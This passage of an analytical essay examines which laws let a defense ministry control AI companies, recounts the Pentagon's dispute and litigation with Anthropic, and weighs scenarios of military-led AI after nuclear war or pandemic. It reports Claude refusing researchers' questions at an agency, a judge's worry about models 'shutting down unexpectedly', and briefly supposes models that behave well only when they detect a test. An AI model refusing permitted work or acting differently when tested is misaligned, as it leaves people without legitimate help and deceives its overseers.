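Other parts of the Act let the government fund production and require information from companies. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reports that the Trump administration invoked the Act in October 2026 to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, and that Congress has extended the law beyond military supply to natural hazards, terrorism and other emergencies. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the secretary of war received authority to make the purchases and commitments. President Biden's 2023 order used the Act's information-gathering power to make companies report on training their largest models, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

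Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents now use a wartime measure as a general tool for intervening in the economy. The fuel program supports his complaint. But a broad definition of national defense does not determine what the government can make an AI company do.

A defense ministry could make at least three demands of such a company. It could demand to be served before other customers, which is the Act's ordinary purpose. It could demand the existing model without the limits on use in the company's contract. Or it could demand a new version, retrained to stop refusing certain tasks.

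The Defense Production Act's wording favors the government, because the president can require any capable company to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defense. But under the regulations, a supplier may normally reject a rated order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply, provided it treats its customers alike. An AI company could call its usage limits regular terms of sale. Government lawyers could reply that terms of sale mean prices and payment dates, and that the Commerce Department, which runs the system, can override the exception.

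The company seems to have a stronger case against a demand for retraining. Changing what a model will do means designing a new product, and the company could also argue that the order violates the First Amendment by forcing its engineers to express something they reject. The courts have not ruled on either demand because the government has not yet tried to enforce one.

### Foreign dealings and secret research

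The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, once he has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury and Commerce Departments usually apply the law. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using it to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who trained very powerful models.

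IEEPA is of little use against an American-funded laboratory that serves American customers. Congress has also exempted most trade in information from the law, and a developer who publishes model weights could claim that exemption. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to regulate imports did not include the power to impose tariffs.

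Secrecy laws leave an even larger gap in a defense ministry's powers over AI companies. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US defense agencies can review patent applications and have the Patent Office order an inventor not to disclose an invention. About 6,000 of these orders are in force. In 1978 the National Security Agency obtained one against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months after an outcry. An AI company can avoid this law by not applying for a patent, and most developers already protect their training methods as trade secrets.

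Restricted Data is the legal category that makes information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Courts have never fully tested the rule. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work, which he had pieced together largely from open sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar material had appeared elsewhere.

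The Atomic Energy Act's "Restricted Data" category could cover a nuclear bomb design that a chatbot produced, but not the method of training the chatbot. Ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, though a Pentagon contract can bring a company's research under those rules. Congress would need to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act to make privately funded AI research secret from the moment it is created.

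### Emergency laws in Britain and China

In May 1940 Parliament let the British government require people to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at its disposal. Ernest Bevin, the minister of labor, used such powers to direct workers into war industries, and from late 1943 he sent some young conscripts, chosen by ballot, to work in coal mines.

Britain's current law is weaker. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations after an event that threatens serious harm to people, the environment or national security. The regulations can requisition property, which could include a data center, with or without compensation. But they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and Parliament must approve them within a week of seeing them. They cannot force anyone into military service or ban a strike. A minister could therefore take over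 an AI company's machines quite quickly but could not stop its engineers from striking.

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since 2010, grants broader powers. Once the national legislature's standing committee approves a mobilization and the president orders it, the authorities can requisition property from companies and individuals, but must compensate them. They can also impose controls on publishing, telecommunications and information networks. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owe defense service, with some exemptions. This service includes support work as well as fighting, so it could plausibly include keeping an AI model running.

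Even under this law, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, directs mobilization jointly with the State Council, China's cabinet, so the army does not simply take over companies.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

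Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI enabled kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The department held that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

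At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, although Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. Hegseth signed two formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, his under secretary for research, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

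The designations rested on two procurement laws. The narrower one protects the Pentagon's own supply chain, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 applies across the government and sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The court said it was weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during the Iran war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

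### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. The narrower law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic met this definition. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth's threat to use the DPA counted against the government because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, yet he called the company a danger a few days later. Officials could have replied that they considered Claude essential without the restrictions and risky with them, but that argument would have concerned contract terms rather than sabotage.

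Much of the case depended on who controlled Claude after delivery. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter the model in the middle of an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems, and could not see what users typed. The two limits were only written terms, and the department already had working copies of the model.

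On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court reasoned that the secretary's judgment only had to be reasonable and that FASCSA does not require the supplier to be malicious. The majority cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions and a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. It treated the dispute as a failed contract negotiation, so it found that the government had not punished Anthropic for its speech. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

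Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read FASCSA as requiring the same bad intent as the other law, and wrote that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The two courts are closer on the law than their results suggest. Steptoe points out that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that the narrower law requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. They differ more on the facts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes the D.C. Circuit for relying on refusals that Anthropic had already fixed and on the theoretical possibility that it would change later versions. Lin's order adds that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused questions, was using the ordinary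 commercial model, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the military operation.

The Pentagon's best argument concerns planning. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, contends that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who builds an operation around a model has good reason to worry that its successor might refuse a task. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer answered at the May hearing that a dissatisfied department could choose not to buy the product. Lin likewise accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. The planning argument justifies buying another company's model, but it is a less convincing reason to make hundreds of other contractors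 drop Anthropic's.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, Foretek (2026) reports. Such petitions rarely succeed, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

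Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. When Steptoe wrote in October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. But Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the company went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, and quotes Michael calling it a supply-chain risk on television the next day. The Pentagon's purchases are evidently too small a part of Anthropic's business for their loss to force the company to give way.

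### The Nvidia report

In November 2026 the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the DPA as leverage over the board of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. This would have been far from the Act's usual purpose. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports about his private life. The board said it did not plan to bring him back, then voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him.

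The emergency law does not let a president change a private company's personnel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. But officials could have applied indirect pressure by using rated orders to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military work unless its board reinstated Huang.

The Pentagon denies the report that its officials discussed using a wartime law to pressure Nvidia's board. An official told Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth, Feinberg nor Michael had proposed this. Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* adds that it was unclear whether the idea reached Trump, and that a person familiar with the board's thinking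 said the board had not felt threatened. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute told the *Post* that the law did not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts, and that export controls would work better.

Both the report and the denial come from unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot yet tell which is right. There is better evidence that the White House itself applied pressure. Trump said openly that he had persuaded the board to take Huang back, and Nvidia acknowledged input from senior levels of the government. Nvidia depends on export licenses, so it would have reason to listen to a president even if nobody mentioned the DPA.

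### Which levers the laws reach

The table sets these laws against the five levers of control. The Pentagon applies few of the American ones by itself.

| Law | Who applies it | Levers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Commerce Department, Pentagon and other agencies, for the president | Priorities; money, through purchases and loans | Unclear reach over contract terms and retraining |
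| Wartime plant seizure | Any department head, for the president | Priorities, custody | War or imminent war, and a refused order |
| IEEPA | Mainly Treasury and Commerce Departments | Money and custody, in foreign dealings | Needs a foreign interest |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Heads of agencies | Money | Only turns a supplier away |
| Invention secrecy | Patent Office, at an agency's request | Publication | Needs a patent application |
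| Restricted Data | Mainly Department of Energy | Publication; people and custody in nuclear work | Nuclear information only |
| Civil Contingencies Act (Britain) | Ministers | Priorities, custody | Lapses after 30 days; no strike bans |
| National Defense Mobilization Law (China) | State Council and Central Military Commission | Priorities, people, publication, custody | Needs a mobilization order |

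None of the American laws lets a ministry run a laboratory against its staff's will. A rated order binds the company, but its employees can still resign. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. The Supreme Court has held since 1918 that a military draft does not violate it, but Congress let the power to draft people lapse in 1973. A new draft would need a new law, and one aimed at AI researchers would have to cover many people well over the usual age. Congress did not conscript civilians for work even during the Second World War, although Roosevelt asked for a national service law in January 1944.

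Officials could still apply pressure by withdrawing security clearances or threatening the visas of the many foreign researchers at American companies, though this might drive people abroad instead of keeping them at work. The threat of the draft helped end the Inglewood strike because the government knew exactly what it wanted each worker to do. A manager would have much more trouble telling whether a reluctant researcher is offering her best ideas than whether a worker is riveting a wing.

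A defense ministry that had an AI model's weights and enough chips could run the model with its own engineers, and might adapt it to new tasks, so it would depend less on the consent of the company's staff. To train a much better successor, it would need people who knew how the company had built the existing model, and under present American law it would have to persuade them to stay.

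## Would a nuclear war or severe pandemic put AI under defense ministries?

There is a reasonable argument that defense ministries would take over AI after a nuclear war or a very severe pandemic. Emergencies move authority to the executive, and leaders would want AI for fighting and rebuilding. Defense bodies would still have protected sites, communications, transport and money when civilian departments had lost much of theirs. AI companies that had lost their electricity, chip deliveries or physical safety would need the state to restore them. However, either disaster could leave a country without a functioning government or without any AI companies, and legal powers over those companies would then be of little use.

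Very little has been published on this exact question. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an online essay, is mainly about the reverse danger, that rapid AI progress could start a war. A footnote predicts that a nuclear war would set the economy back without destroying most technological progress, and that surviving powers would be more fearful and have more reason to rush for powerful AI. It does not discuss who would run that effort. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a 2025 forum post, argues that few people have explored how governments might take control, but it does not consider a country that has just suffered a disaster. The Cairo Review lists disasters that might trigger a takeover but says little about how they would affect AI companies.

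### Plans for governing after an attack

Emergencies strengthen the executive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the American health secretary declared a public health emergency in January 2020, and the president declared a national emergency that March and approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states.

Plans for nuclear war go much further. In 1952 President Truman ordered federal departments to prepare to continue their essential functions "at the Seat of Government and elsewhere," according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Black Vault's *Federal Emergency Plan D / Presidential Emergency Action Documents (PEADs)* describes two more plans from that period. Mobilization Plan C covered the three weeks before a global nuclear war, and Plan D-Minus covered the immediate aftermath of a catastrophic attack. Officials call this continuity-of-government planning.

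Its most powerful instruments are presidential emergency action documents, secret plans that began under President Eisenhower in response to the threat of nuclear war. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, these plans have over the years provided for martial law, military areas like those of the Second World War, censorship of the news, and a general warrant to search and seize people and property. A president could try to use such a warrant to seize a data center, though the courts might object if they were still operating.

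Outsiders cannot tell whether the current documents mention AI. The Brennan Center (2022) reports that the George W. Bush Presidential Library released more than 500 pages about reviews of the documents conducted between 2004 and 2008, and withheld another 6,000 in full. A column in The Nation (2026) describes fears that President Trump might use the documents in a political crisis around the midterm elections. Those fears are about an elected president using documents that are his to use, and moving power to the executive does not by itself move it to the armed forces.

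The best-known plan for running American industry after a nuclear attack relied on civilians. In 1958 Eisenhower secretly chose a group of administrators, several of them from private business. Frank Stanton, president of the broadcaster CBS, would have run communications; George Baker, a Harvard business professor, transport; and Harold Boeschenstein, head of a glass-fiber company, industrial production. Eisenhower wanted businessmen to manage factories even though he had commanded the Allied armies in Europe and knew what generals could do.

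### What a bunker could run

The armed forces would start with the advantage of having radios that work without the telephone network, fuel reserves, aircraft, engineers and people who will go where they are sent. Civilian agencies also have some protected sites. The Federal Emergency Management Agency runs the Mount Weather bunker in Virginia, and the Pentagon has its own at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania. But no civilian agency could move supplies on a similar scale, so soldiers would probably do much of the relief work.

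These advantages would help less with building new AI models. A large modern cluster can draw a gigawatt of power, or 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter of fuel, so the cluster would need 6 million liters a day, or about 200 road tankers. No army would burn that much fuel on a cluster while its vehicles needed it. The cluster would have to wait for the public grid or have its own power station and a working fuel supply.

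A chip shortage would develop more slowly. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from the Netherlands and materials from Japan. A war that stopped this trade would leave each country with the chips it already had. If a tenth of a cluster's working chips failed each year (an illustrative figure) and none were replaced, 59 percent would still work after five years. Any large surviving cluster would be very valuable, and a government would have good reason to guard it.

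Running an existing model takes far less power and hardware than training a new one. The Pentagon already has copies of several companies' models on its own networks, and a protected site with a few racks of chips could keep one running for military planners. A defense ministry might therefore come out of a nuclear war with the best working model in the country, but with no means of building a better one and no research program to direct.

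### Who would want AI, and who would need help?

Leaders would value AI most if an enemy still had nuclear weapons. Lawfare raises the possibility that one nuclear power's AI system could disable another's arsenal, which would let the first threaten a strike without fear of retaliation. No government facing such an enemy could ignore that prospect. Even an unrealistic prospect could prompt a military program, since the fear that Germany was building a bomb was enough to start the American one.

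The value of AI for recovery is less certain. Models could help plan repairs to the grid, estimate harvests from satellite images or design drugs. But a gigawatt used for training could instead power about 800,000 average American homes. A government short of electricity would have to justify training a model while hospitals and water pumps went without power. It could get much of the benefit by running the models it already had.

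The Cairo Review notes that AI companies already rely on the government for access to chips, power, permits and foreign markets. A disaster would make all of these harder to obtain, so the companies would certainly need help. But most of this help comes from civilian agencies. In the United States, the Energy Department deals with the grid, and the Commerce Department deals with chip exports and priority orders. An AI company could therefore become completely dependent on the state without receiving instructions from a defense ministry.

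China shows the same difference. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures if it faced a crisis over Taiwan, a military confrontation with the United States, or sanctions that cut off its computing power. Even then, it says, the first moves would probably be tighter licensing, compulsory government access and control over who gets computing power. Civilian regulators and the Communist Party could do all of this. For the United States, the Cairo Review warns that private companies will keep their autonomy until a crisis leads to a rushed and legally improvised intervention. The armed forces would then have an advantage simply because they already have contracts, secure networks and people on duty.

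### What damage did to the wartime programs

The main objection to the argument is that a country that has just lost some of its largest cities may have no frontier AI program for its military to direct. When the United States put physics and computing under military direction, its cities, factories and universities were intact.

The Soviet Union is the best example of military need pulling scientists away from a new technology. Nuclear research there halted after Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, according to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway, 2004), a review of Arkadii Kruglov's book of the same name. Igor Kurchatov, who would later lead the bomb project, helped to protect warships against magnetic mines. The state wanted physicists for such work because it could save ships that year, when building a bomb was impossible.

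Stalin authorized new research in September 1942, fifteen months after the invasion. According to The New York Review of Books, the decision was difficult because the Germans were still advancing and the country was in a desperate position. He considered it because of intelligence that Britain thought a bomb feasible and that Germany had its own project. Even a government fighting for survival can therefore restart research if it fears a rival, but it may have very few resources to spare.

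Stalin could not have sped up the Soviet nuclear program just by giving it higher priority. Ord reports that the Soviets had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943, when a graphite reactor needed about 50. They also had very little heavy water and no plant to make more. Uranium they captured in Germany at the end of the war brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year.

The later Soviet experience weakens the objection, however, because terrible damage did not prevent a crash program once the fighting had stopped and everyone knew that a bomb would work. The war had killed about 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined much of the west of the country, and a famine followed in 1946. Yet Stalin made the bomb an urgent industrial project in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. By the late 1940s hundreds of thousands of people were working at the atomic sites, including builders,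 many of them prisoners. The first test came in 1949.

AI models are already known to work, whereas the atomic bomb was still unproven in 1941. A damaged state today would therefore have less reason to hesitate over military AI than Stalin had over the bomb. But it would find it harder to replace what it had lost. The Soviet Union could send prisoners to mine uranium, while advanced chips can't be produced by forced labor because they depend on specialized suppliers in several countries.

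Germany provides only limited evidence about the effects of wartime damage, because German Army Ordnance had given up on a bomb in 1942, before the heaviest raids. Bombing then delayed a program that the army had already decided it did not need. It drove Germany's physicists out of Berlin to small towns in the southwest, and in February 1944 it wrecked the institute where Otto Hahn had discovered fission. According to Ord, the Germans first tried an efficient reactor layout only in February 1945 and came very close to a chain reaction, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

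In Japan, the military still controlled nuclear research at the end of the war, but shortages and bombing had left it with almost nothing to run. The country had very little uranium and asked Germany for some. A German submarine carrying about half a tonne of uranium oxide to Japan surrendered to the US Navy in May 1945. A month earlier, an air raid on Tokyo had burned down the building that held the army project's separation equipment.

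Britain responded to its shortages by sending scientists to an ally with more resources. A damaged country with an AI industry could do the same with its researchers, and could send its model weights much more easily. The researchers might then work under a foreign defense ministry.

The United States in 1942 most resembles a country frightened by a catastrophe but not hit by it. If a nuclear war devastated one leading AI country and spared another, the spared country would still have its data centers and engineers, and it would have a strong reason to fear the future. Its defense ministry would be better placed to take over an AI industry than the devastated country's ministry.

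### Operation Warp Speed

The wartime bomb programs are a poor guide to a pandemic, because a pandemic kills people without destroying buildings. The closest recent case is Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop, make and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. It was a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Pentagon, chaired by the secretaries of both departments. *COVID-19* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, gives the fullest account of how the two departments divided the work.

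The Pentagon did a large share of the program's work. It signed contracts with vaccine companies on behalf of HHS, using flexible agreements that appealed to firms that did not normally work with the government. Military officials worked inside vaccine factories to help with supplies, and some served temporarily as quality control staff. Others protected the supply chain from foreign interference. An April 2021 agreement gave Pentagon officials the lead on three of the program's five initiatives: vaccine development; supply, production and distribution; and security. HHS led the work on treatments, and the two departments shared research and contracting.

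The military directed private industry less than the program's formal structure suggests. By September 2021, the Pentagon had only 76 officials on the program, while hundreds of people from the health agencies had worked on it. The officer who led vaccine development oversaw the work in coordination with six companies, which kept their own scientists and laboratories. The companies published their main trial results in medical journals, so the Pentagon did not control publication.

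How much government oversight a company accepted depended largely on how it was paid. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) compares six companies' vaccine contracts. Pfizer took no federal money to develop its vaccine. It agreed to sell the first 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, to be paid only after regulators had authorized the vaccine and the company had delivered the doses. The other five companies accepted development money and let government officials into their plants. Moderna, for example, received $430 million in April 2020 for trials and related work, and then a $1.2 billion production contract that paid it as it met milestones. Officials admitted they knew less about Pfizer's production than about the other companies'.

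An AI company with its own money and power supply could insist on terms like Pfizer's. A company that needed the government to restore its electricity would be closer to Moderna's position and might have to let officials in. Government funding let officials see inside the vaccine plants, but the Pentagon did not design the vaccines. Moderna developed its vaccine with scientists from the National Institutes of Health, a civilian agency.

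Civilian agencies kept the decisions that mattered most to patients. The Food and Drug Administration authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. GAO found that vaccine development followed traditional practices with some changes, such as overlapping trial phases. A committee advising the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended who should get the first doses, and states could choose a different order. But the partnership allocated doses to each state and territory, based on adult population.

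The program cost at least $20 billion by March 2021 and more than $30 billion by early 2022, according to Rappler. It was designed to be temporary, and the first agreement between the departments was set to expire on 31 January 2021. They extended it twice, and the partnership dissolved on 31 December 2021, about eighteen months after it began. By contrast, the Army kept the atomic plants after 1945 until Congress created a new owner by law.

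Even so, the Pentagon could not leave completely. It agreed to keep buying vaccines and supplies for HHS until at least September 2023. GAO reviewed HHS's plans for taking over seven areas of the work and found that in four of them, HHS had identified staff shortages but had no documented strategy to fix them. HHS rejected GAO's workforce recommendation. A civilian department that has relied on military buyers and logistics experts for eighteen months may not have replacements ready when they are due to leave.

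The military was less involved in computing than in vaccines during COVID-19. In March 2020 the White House science office, the Department of Energy and IBM set up a consortium, which companies and universities joined voluntarily, to give researchers free supercomputer time to study the virus. Nobody proposed putting Google's AI laboratories under the Pentagon, though AI was much less capable then. COVID-19 was milder than the pandemics that would count as a catastrophe here, because the American government kept functioning throughout. A much deadlier disease could keep power station crews and data center technicians at home, and soldiers might then have to run facilities they only assisted in 2020.

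### Four catastrophes

The argument for military leadership is strongest after a nuclear war with a surviving rival. The enemy would still have weapons, the fighting might resume, and both sides might hope that AI could find the other's submarines or break into its command systems. Secrecy would seem essential. But large data centers are easy to find and might already have been targets. The defense ministry would also have to choose between AI and more familiar needs such as missiles, air defenses and food for its troops. Stalin's choices in 1941 and 1945 suggest that those needs would win while the fighting lasted and that AI would have a better chance soon afterward.

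If a nuclear war left no enemy able to threaten the country, the military would have much less reason to pursue AI. The armed forces might still govern large areas because nobody else could, and they could end up running data centers along with ports and railways. Unlike in the Manhattan Project, officers would then control AI without much interest in advancing it. Fear of countries that had stayed out of the war could restore some of that interest.

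In a natural pandemic, there is no enemy to race, and health agencies have the most urgent task. Operation Warp Speed suggests that the armed forces would help with contracts, transport and security, while companies and civilian scientists kept control of the research. AI companies might have to give vaccine designers priority on their computers, but a health ministry could arrange this through ordinary priority orders, without giving the military any role in AI.

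If a pandemic were deliberate, the response would depend heavily on who released the disease. If another state did it, governments would treat the outbreak as an act of war, and defense ministries would gain authority while data centers were still intact. If the attackers were terrorists, the response might be more civilian. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI led the investigation and concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory was responsible. Congress gave much of the new biodefense money to the civilian National Institutes of Health.

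If attackers used AI to help design a disease, governments would have another reason to step in. They would want to identify the model and stop anyone else from using it. The Cairo Review includes biological misuse of a model among the events that could lead Beijing to take harder measures. Officials would then mainly restrict who could download or use capable models. Either an intelligence agency or a civilian licensing body could enforce those restrictions.

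### Putting numbers on the argument

A rough calculation shows how much the damage matters. Suppose that after a nuclear war with a surviving rival, a leading AI country has a 0.7 chance of still having a working state. If it does, frontier AI work has a 0.5 chance of still being feasible. If both are true, a defense body has a 0.6 chance of leading the work. These figures are illustrative, since no data exist to estimate them.

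The chance of defense-led AI work is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21, and the chance that AI work continues under someone else is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14. In the remaining 0.65, there is no frontier AI work. The chance of defense leadership is therefore 0.6 if we assume that AI development will continue, but 0.21 if we forecast from today, before knowing how bad the damage will be. People who agree on every number can still seem to disagree if some report 0.6 and others report 0.21.

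The table repeats the calculation for the other catastrophes, again with invented figures.

| Catastrophe | Working state | AI work feasible | Defense leads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, surviving rival | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Nuclear war, no surviving rival | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Natural pandemic | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Deliberate pandemic | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.29 |

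With these figures, a deliberate pandemic is more likely than a nuclear war to lead to defense-led AI because more AI work would survive it, even though a defense ministry would be less likely to take charge of that work. This ranking holds as long as the chance of defense leadership after a deliberate pandemic is above about 0.29, because 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.29 is roughly 0.21, the figure for nuclear war.

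The result for nuclear war also depends more on whether AI work would be feasible than on whether defense ministries would lead it. Raising the chance of feasibility from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the total from 0.21 to about 0.38, while raising the chance of defense leadership from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise it to about 0.32. Better information about which clusters, power lines and chip supplies would survive could therefore improve the forecast more than further argument about military leaders' preferences.

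These figures are all for a country hit by the catastrophe. For a leading AI country spared by a nuclear war, the chance of a working state might be 0.95, and the chance that AI work was feasible might be 0.8, allowing for the loss of foreign chips. With the same 0.6 chance of defense leadership, the overall chance would be about 0.46, more than twice the figure for the damaged country.

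## What would a defense-led AI project mean for secrecy and safety?

A defense ministry that took charge of AI after a catastrophe would have to decide what to keep secret and from whom. Tighter security would protect models from theft and might allow more time for safety work. It would also deny access to many of the people who now find faults in those models, because they work for other companies, foreign governments or small nonprofit groups.

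### Guarding the weights

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues in detail that AI laboratories should be guarded like weapons sites. A spy who copies a model's weights gives a rival everything the developer spent years producing, which Aschenbrenner compares to Nazi Germany receiving a duplicate of every bomb built at Los Alamos. Soviet spies obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb, but Soviet workers still had to make the plutonium, whereas a government that stole a model would need only enough chips to run it.

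Aschenbrenner also wants to protect "algorithmic secrets," the methods that let a developer train a better model on the same hardware. He estimates that stealing them could help China as much as having a computing cluster ten times larger. He considers them the more urgent problem because researchers develop them years before a finished model uses them.

Aschenbrenner's argument for secrecy is partly about safety. A thief can remove a model's safeguards, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Theft would also help other countries catch up with the leader sooner. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, while a lead of one or two months would leave none.

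Most of the measures he proposes resemble those Groves used. Data centers would be fortified and disconnected from outside networks. Researchers would need security clearances, work in rooms built for handling secrets, and know only their own part of the project. Data centers that run finished models would have the same protection, which would make ordinary public use very difficult.

No AI company had reached level 3 of RAND's five-level security scale by September 2024, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Level 3 should stop organized criminals and disloyal employees, and the top two levels are meant to stop foreign governments. Companies have had two years to improve since then. Theft of model weights or methods was among the most common events in the games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*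 (2024). The games show what players think of doing, so they are weak evidence of how often real spies would succeed.

The highest level of security would take time to build. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that closing every avenue of espionage could take years and deprive American companies of the foreign researchers they rely on. Aschenbrenner would accept a slowdown of about 10 percent to keep the results from China, but he expects a much greater one if the government imposes extreme measures without preparation. A ministry that took over after a catastrophe could well be unprepared, and would then have to run research in insecure buildings or delay it while contractors rebuilt them. Clearance rules that normally require American citizenship would also exclude some safety researchers.

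### Classifying safety research

A ministry that tried to classify only dangerous capabilities would probably classify much of the safety research too. To learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers have to find ways to draw out that ability. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) points out that the same methods could help people misuse the model. It adds that safety research often makes a model more reliable, and therefore more useful to a rival.

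Secret findings cannot reach everyone who needs them. Suppose cleared researchers discovered that a common training method produces models that behave well only when they detect a test. Hospitals, banks and foreign companies using models trained the same way would have the same problem and no warning. Workers at Oak Ridge stored uranium dangerously because secrecy had kept them from learning about the risk.

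Classification would also reduce the number of reviewers. In computer security, "security by obscurity" means relying on the secrecy of a design to protect it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" And What They Mean for Transparent AI* (2025) recounts how the field learned from systems that engineers had built too quickly and examined too little, some of which caused major security problems. Specialists now distrust systems without a long record of testing. Designers of modern ciphers usually publish the method and keep only the key secret.

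A defense ministry could copy that arrangement by guarding the weights and publishing what testers learn about them. Publishing would work for many findings, such as evidence that a training method encourages deception. It would work less well for instructions on defeating a model's safeguards, since anyone could use them until the developer fixed the flaw. A ministry could also give some outside experts security clearances, as the weapons program did before its 1952 hydrogen bomb test. These experts could criticize the project's work from inside but could not openly compare it with work elsewhere.

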